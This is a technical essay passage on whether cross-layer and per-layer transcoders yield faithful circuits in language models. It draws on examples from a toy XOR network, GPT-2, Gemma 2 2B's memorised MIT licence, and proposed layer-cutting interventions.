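A common reply to both objections is that a method should at least work in the easiest case. *How Far Can Observation Take Us*, an online essay about finding circuits in a tiny XOR network, argues that a single failure there makes a technique untrustworthy. That claim is too strong if it means that every result of the technique is suspect, since a CLT might fail on this network and succeed on most prompts in a language model. But such a failure does refute the assumption that perfect reconstruction and high sparsity guarantee the right path.

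Lange argues that a CLT with features in only one layer can reconstruct the network perfectly but cannot be faithful to it, because the network computes the function in two steps. This is a response to critics who ask why the missing step matters if the CLT computes the right function.

Inputs other than ±1 could produce a wrong prediction, but they don't necessarily reveal which replacement has the wrong path. If the true input above is doubled to $(2,-2,-2,2)$, the network computes $e = h = 3$ and $i = 5$. A JumpReLU feature without a bias term doubles its activation when its input doubles, so the twelve-feature table and a transcoder that copied the network's five neurons would both give $i = 2$. They would be wrong by the same amount, although only the table has the wrong path. Setting the intermediate values to zero distinguishes the two.

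### A language model with known parts

The Boolean network has known paths but differs greatly from a language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories, using a method that makes the parts of its MLPs easy to identify. Each MLP has 8,192 ReLU neurons, and on each token it keeps the eight strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Its output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the form a transcoder assumes.

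These neurons are also much easier to interpret than usual. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most. The model then used only the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

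The researchers trained transcoders to imitate the third MLP, with 8,192 features to match its number of neurons. Each neuron has a key, the direction it reads, and a value, the direction it writes. For each true vector $u_i$ they found the most similar vector $r_j$ among the transcoder's encoders (for keys) or decoders (for values), and averaged the cosine similarities over all $N$ neurons:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(u_i, r_j).$$

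The table gives results for five transcoders, two of which use variants of TopK. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka training also requires smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the output.

| Transcoder | Normalised squared error | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 16 active features | 0.0068 | 0.593 | 0.720 |
| TopK, 8 active features | 0.0094 | 0.564 | 0.709 |
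| BatchTopK, 8 active features | 0.0099 | 0.564 | 0.701 |
| TopK, 4 active features | 0.0237 | 0.493 | 0.661 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active features | 0.0361 | 0.422 | 0.559 |

Random vectors would score roughly 0.24 on this measure, since the best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions is always somewhat similar to the target. All five transcoders scored much higher than that, and they also recovered the values better than SAEs trained on the MLP's output, which scored between 0.365 and 0.469. Lower error doesn't fully explain this advantage, because the SAE with eight active features had about the same error as the Matryoshka transcoder, 0.0358, but scored 0.464 compared with the transcoder's 0.559.

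Among these transcoders, those with lower reconstruction error recovered both keys and values better, but much remained unrecovered even when the error was very low. The TopK transcoder with eight active features had the same form and size as the MLP, so it could have copied the neurons perfectly. Its error was under 1%, yet its average cosine with the true keys was 0.564, an angle of about 56 degrees. Rare neurons may partly explain this low average, because they count as much as common ones in it but hardly affect the reconstruction error. Scoring common and rare neurons separately would show how much they contribute.

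All five transcoders recovered values better than keys, as one would expect from training on outputs. The reconstruction error directly penalises a feature that writes in the wrong direction, but an error in the direction it reads can go undetected, as with the feature that reads $q$ instead of $p$.

Recovering the keys and values well would still not establish the paths between them. The researchers matched keys and values separately, so the best match for a neuron's key may belong to one feature and the best match for its value to another. In that case no single feature would link the right input to the right output.

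Errors also combine from layer to layer, because a direct connection between two PLT features depends on a decoder and an encoder. Suppose a neuron writes exactly the direction that a later neuron reads, so their true cosine is 1. If one feature recovers the value with a cosine of 0.709, another recovers the key with a cosine of 0.564, and the two errors are unrelated, the cosine between the features is about 0.40. If the errors point in opposite directions, the cosine can be as low as −0.18, and the graph would show inhibition where the network has excitation.

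Even if a CLT perfectly recovered a neuron's key and value, it might not be mechanistically faithful. Like the replacement that skips $u$, it could contain an accurate copy of a first-layer neuron alongside other features that write the second layer's output directly.

Korznikov and colleagues compared features at one MLP and did not test paths through several transcoders. Their model would suit such a test, because researchers can ablate its neurons one at a time and know exactly what they have removed. For 15 of 16 prompts, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gave the expected next token at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Researchers could train PLTs and a CLT on all five MLPs and check whether their graphs contain the same intermediate steps as these circuits.

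## Circuits compared across replacements of the same language model

Researchers can compare replacements of a language model even when they have no correct graph to check them against. They build one attribution graph from a CLT and another from PLTs, using the same network and prompt, and look for paths that appear in only one graph. Both replacements imitate the same network, so if their paths differ, either at least one graph misdescribes the network's steps or the two describe the same steps at different levels of detail. The comparison does not show which graph is wrong. Agreement between the graphs is also limited evidence that they are correct, because both kinds of transcoder are trained on similar data under similar pressure towards sparsity and could make the same mistake.

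Merging nodes helps to distinguish a difference in detail from a real conflict between graphs. Suppose the PLT graph has the path $A_1 \to A_2 \to B$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ stand for the same concept, and the CLT graph has $A \to B$. Merging $A_1$ and $A_2$ makes the graphs the same. But if the PLT graph has $A \to M \to B$, where $M$ is a different concept, the graphs imply different effects of removing $M$ from the network. $B$ should weaken according to the PLT graph and stay unchanged according to the CLT graph.

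### Path lengths and the Copenhagen prompt

Ameisen and colleagues measured how many steps separate the input tokens from the output. In terms of the matrix $A$ of normalised edge weights defined earlier, the influence of all paths with at most $\ell$ steps from a token to the output node $o$ is

$$P_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\ \sum_{s\ \text{a token}} (A^i)_{os},$$

which approaches the replacement score $R$ as $\ell$ grows. The average path length, with each path weighted by its influence, is then

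$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \ell\,(P_\ell - P_{\ell-1}), \qquad P_0 = 0.$$

The averages given earlier, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs, are for the Copenhagen prompt only. The researchers also plotted influence by path length for a set of pretraining-style prompts, and they call shorter paths one of the CLT's most important advantages.

The difference would probably be larger if the transcoders made no errors, because the average counts only paths that start at a token, and longer paths lose more of their influence to error nodes. If 20% of the input at every step comes from errors, a two-step path keeps 64% of its influence and a seven-step path keeps 21%. If influence would otherwise be split evenly between paths of these two lengths, the measured average would be 3.2 steps, while the true average would be 4.5.

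Much of the PLT graph's extra length comes from a sequence of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaces with features at layer 1. If this were the only difference, the two graphs would differ just in level of detail, since merging the seven features would make them much the same.

The mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark in the PLT graph is harder to reconcile with the CLT graph. No feature can influence an earlier layer, so the reinforcement has to alternate across layers. Copenhagen at one layer promotes Denmark at the next, which promotes Copenhagen at a later one. Merging all the features for each concept in the PLT graph would leave arrows in both directions, but the CLT graph has no arrow from Denmark to Copenhagen. If a researcher suppressed Denmark in the middle layers, the PLT graph therefore predicts a weaker Copenhagen signal later on, while the CLT graph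 predicts no change.

### What merging gains

A plausible cause of repetition across layers is that the network must keep amplifying information as the residual stream grows. Heimersheim and Turner observed exponential growth in three families of open models and conjectured that it makes room for new information. A layer can write new vectors at a larger scale, so that normalisation shrinks an old vector's share without the layer having to erase it. If the stream grew by 10% per layer, a vector that no layer amplified would have 39% of its original strength after ten layers, once normalised.

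Besides merging repeated features, a CLT reduces what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking, in which one feature in a repeated sequence is missing from the PLTs and the trace ends at an error node. If each of seven features had an independent 90% chance of being present, the whole chain would be intact only 48% of the time, while a single CLT feature would be present 90% of the time.

Other groups have found a similar but smaller advantage for CLTs. In a 2025 overview by researchers from several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used 260 prompts to compare GPT-2 transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs at the same sparsity, but the difference was not dramatic. Shorter paths raise replacement scores, so this result is better evidence that CLTs produce complete graphs than that the paths in those graphs are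 faithful to the model.

Short paths can also reflect what the model actually computes. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the overview shows a graph of Gemma 2 2B in which features for Texas lead to features for saying "Austin", alongside direct paths from Dallas to Austin. A network may use both routes at once, in which case a CLT graph showing only the direct route and a PLT graph showing only the Texas route would both be incomplete.

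### A known circuit at another grain

Graphs can also differ from an earlier account of a circuit without contradicting it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and used it to study the greater-than task, the year-completion task described earlier. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this task to individual neurons that lower the scores of years before the one in the prompt and raise the scores of later years.

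Goodfire built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely tokens. It then varied the year in the prompt and measured how these features affected the scores of all two-digit years. One feature was active only for starting years from 06 to 14, where it promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. Another promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, and depended little on the starting year, so it would promote "62" even when the starting year was 1790. Other features responded to whether a number was odd or even.

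None of these features computes "greater than" the way the neurons do, but several narrow features could do so together if each covered a different range of years. The researchers also chose the features from a single prompt, which favours narrow ones, while the earlier study combined statistics from many prompts. A fairer test would add up the effects of all active features for each starting year and compare the total with the neurons' total. If the totals matched, the two accounts would differ mainly in how they divide the computation among components.

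Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar mismatch for addition. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show tables of features for particular combinations of inputs. The overview attributes this mismatch to training, which rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometry.

### Where the features and the attributions lie

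*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports preliminary evidence that CLTs and PLTs can suggest sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. If CLTs skip steps because they are penalised little for extra decoders, as the Boolean network suggests, their active features should be concentrated in the early layers.

To test this, Lange and colleagues trained JumpReLU CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer. They aimed for 12 to 15 active features per layer and standardised the activations so that layers with larger values would not dominate the loss. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features at every layer. The researchers trained the PLTs on the same activations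 and summed the losses across layers, so the imbalance probably comes from the cross-layer design rather than from something peculiar to GPT-2's first layer.

Legitimate merging would also produce an imbalance. A concept that persists through GPT-2's twelve layers might need a feature in every PLT but only one feature, at layer 0, in a CLT. Suppose each PLT has $r$ active features that repeat something from layer 0 and $s$ that are specific to its layer. A CLT that merged only the repeats would have $r+s$ active features at layer 0 and $s$ at each later layer. A threefold difference would require $r = 2s$, which means two thirds of the active PLT features at a typical layer would be repeats. Researchers could check this by matching features across the PLTs. If far fewer were repeats, merging could not explain the imbalance.

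The number of active features peaked at layer 16 in the Qwen3-8B CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues, so not all CLTs have their peak at layer 0. From layer 5 to layer 27, this number correlated at 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct under equal budgets. Some layers may need more features than others, so a uniform L0 is not the right standard. The last layers fit the shortcut account better. Earlier features supplied part of their output, and they received very few features of their own, although their FVU under equal budgets was still around 25%. The last nine layers were also the only ones reconstructed less accurately than under equal budgets.

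In another experiment, Lange and colleagues compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using an open CLT and Google's Gemma Scope PLTs. The prompts were memorised sequences, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet in equal parts. The researchers' description gives 60 prompts but the caption of their plot gives 45, so the plotted result may cover only part of the set. With $E_\ell$ for the edges that leave features in layer $\ell$, their description corresponds to the cumulative share

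$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\ \sum_{e \in E_\ell,\ w_e > 0} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\ \sum_{e \in E_\ell,\ w_e > 0} w_e}.$$

This share grew roughly linearly with depth for the PLTs, whereas nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT.

An edge counts towards the layer where its source feature reads, even if the feature writes twenty layers later. A merged feature's whole contribution therefore counts towards the first layer of the sequence it replaces. The sum also leaves out negative edges. If one always-active feature contributes +50 to a target and another contributes −49, the sum includes 50, although the pair adds only 1. This omission may matter here, because many of the early CLT features in the licence example below were active regardless of the text.

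Even so, "nearly all" is hard to explain by merging alone. When a prediction depends on information from several tokens, attention has to combine that information before an MLP can process it, and only one or two attention modules have run by layer 1. A CLT whose later features contribute almost nothing can represent few such combinations. Recomputing the shares with negative edges and without always-active features would show how much of the concentration remains.

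### The MIT licence

The most detailed comparison uses the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. The licence permits users to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of a program. Given the text up to "and/or", the model predicts " sell" with a probability of almost 100%.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features at the word "or" produce this prediction. One promotes "sell" in all its forms, such as "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Only " sell" has strong support from both. The list features receive input from the verbs in the text and from features for software and legal contexts. The "sell" features receive input from a larger circuit that separately detects the "and/or" construction and the setting of a software licence.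 They also receive direct input from words specific to the MIT licence, and these direct connections may be the memorised part. Lange and colleagues conclude that the model's general grammar remains active and that memorisation adds a correction to it.

The CLT graph also contains a feature for saying "sell" and one that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are always active. The graph shows none of the present-tense features and suggests a lookup from memorised words to the next word. A reader of the CLT graph might expect the model to fail on a slightly altered licence, while a reader of the PLT graph would expect it to continue with another suitable verb.

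Lange and colleagues tested whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features fired at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. The features are clearly not specific to the licence, but they did not fire as expected in the other 9 lists, so "present-tense list" is at best an incomplete description of what activates them.

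The researchers then steered two of these features, at layers 22 and 25, by a factor of −0.7, and the model's prediction changed from " sell" to " selling". The same features were active on an invented licence with a similar list of verbs, and steering them there moved the predictions towards forms such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

This is good evidence that the features' decoder directions control the form of the verb, but less evidence about the steps that lead to the features. Layer 25 is the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, so a change there reaches the logits without passing through another MLP, and only three MLPs follow layer 22. Multiplying the features by −0.7 also subtracts 1.7 times their original contribution, which could change " sell" to " selling" even if a memorised route were enough to produce " sell" by itself. Setting the features to zero would test whether the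 model needs them on the real licence.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the network may produce this continuation by lookup, as the CLT suggests, and that the PLTs may add intermediate structure the network does not use. In the activation test, the present-tense features respond to the same kind of text in unrelated settings, which makes it less likely that they are artefacts. But the network could have a general circuit for verbs and still rely on memory for this licence.

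A difference in training could also explain the missing features, since different groups trained the Gemma CLT and the Gemma Scope PLTs with different recipes. On Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues found that 41.2% of the features in their JumpReLU CLT never fired over roughly the last 8 million training tokens, compared with 3.2% in the CLT that used their own rule. The JumpReLU CLT also left 32% of the variance unexplained, while the other left 27%. If two CLTs for the same network can differ this much, the cross-layer design need not be the reason a feature is missing from one of them. The licence is also an awkward test case because CLTs seem to fail on memorised text in general.

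To narrow down the cause, researchers could measure how much of the CLT's reconstruction of the layer 22 MLP output lies along the decoder direction of the PLT's present-tense feature. If this component were present but came from features in layers 0 and 1, the CLT would be bypassing an intermediate step. If it were absent, the CLT would have failed to reconstruct that part of the output, which would then belong to an error node.

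### Cutting the link between two layers

An intervention on the network itself could settle some of these disagreements. Suppose layer $A$ writes a concept with strength $a$ along direction $d$, and a later layer $B$ writes something related. To find out whether $B$ uses what $A$ wrote, a researcher subtracts $A$'s contribution from the input of $B$'s MLP but leaves it in the residual stream:

$$y_B^{cut} = \mathrm{MLP}_B(x_B - a\,d), \qquad r_B = x_B + y_B^{cut}.$$

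An ordinary ablation would remove $a\,d$ from the stream as well, and the output might then change because later layers no longer receive $A$'s contribution directly. With the targeted cut, any change in the output must come from $B$'s response.

Lange and colleagues, who proposed the test, call it the cleanest way to tell parallel work from a multi-step computation. But the cut would also weaken the output of a layer that amplifies the Copenhagen signal, because that layer has to read the signal first. Telling amplification from a new step therefore requires knowing the direction of $B$'s output.

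| What layer $B$ does | $B$'s output after the cut | Direction of $B$'s output |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the same feature in parallel | Hardly changes | Close to $A$'s |
| Amplifies what $A$ wrote | Shrinks | Close to $A$'s |
| Computes something new from what $A$ wrote | Shrinks or changes | Different from $A$'s |

One CLT feature is enough in the parallel case. In the amplification case, it is a convenient summary but predicts the wrong result if someone interrupts the chain halfway. When $B$ computes something new, the CLT needs a separate feature at $B$.

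The cut is harder to make in a language model than in the Boolean network. Researchers would have to take $d$ from a transcoder, which may have the direction slightly wrong. Layers between $A$ and $B$ may have copied or transformed the signal, so $B$ could still receive it by another route after the cut. Subtracting the whole contribution might also give the MLP an input unlike any it receives on ordinary text. Substituting the contribution from a similar prompt would reduce that problem.

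Nobody appears to have published this test for transcoder features in a language model. The closest experiment concerns whole MLPs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) returns to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and ablates its early MLPs singly and in pairs. If $E_i$ is the damage from ablating MLP $i$ and $E_{ij}$ the damage from ablating both $i$ and $j$, their interaction is

$$X_{ij} = E_{ij} - E_i - E_j .$$

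In a chain, ablating the earlier MLP already removes part of the later one's useful input, so ablating both does less damage than the sum of the separate effects and $X_{ij}$ is negative. If two MLPs do overlapping work, each can partly compensate for the loss of the other, so ablating both does more damage than the sum and $X_{ij}$ is positive. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the task score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which gives an interaction of +0.216. MLPs 2 and 3 also had a positive interaction. MLP 0 had negative interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, as did MLP 1 with MLP 3.

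The early layers of one small circuit therefore contain both chains and overlapping work, so it is risky to assume that every feature repeated across layers is redundant, or that every CLT feature with a long reach hides an intermediate step. The interaction score cannot separate chains from overlap when a pair of layers does both. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had described MLP 3 as relying on MLP 2, and the positive score could mean either that MLP 3 does not rely on MLP 2 or that their overlap outweighs the reliance. The targeted cut would distinguish these possibilities, because it measures what MLP 3 does without MLP 2's contribution and leaves the rest of MLP 2's influence in place.

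For the MIT licence, researchers could make the same cut by removing the contributions of earlier PLT features from the input to the layer 22 MLP, then measure how much that MLP still writes along the present-tense direction. A large drop after they removed the middle-layer features would support the PLT graph. If the output fell only when they removed the contributions of layers 0 and 1, the CLT's short path would be the better account.
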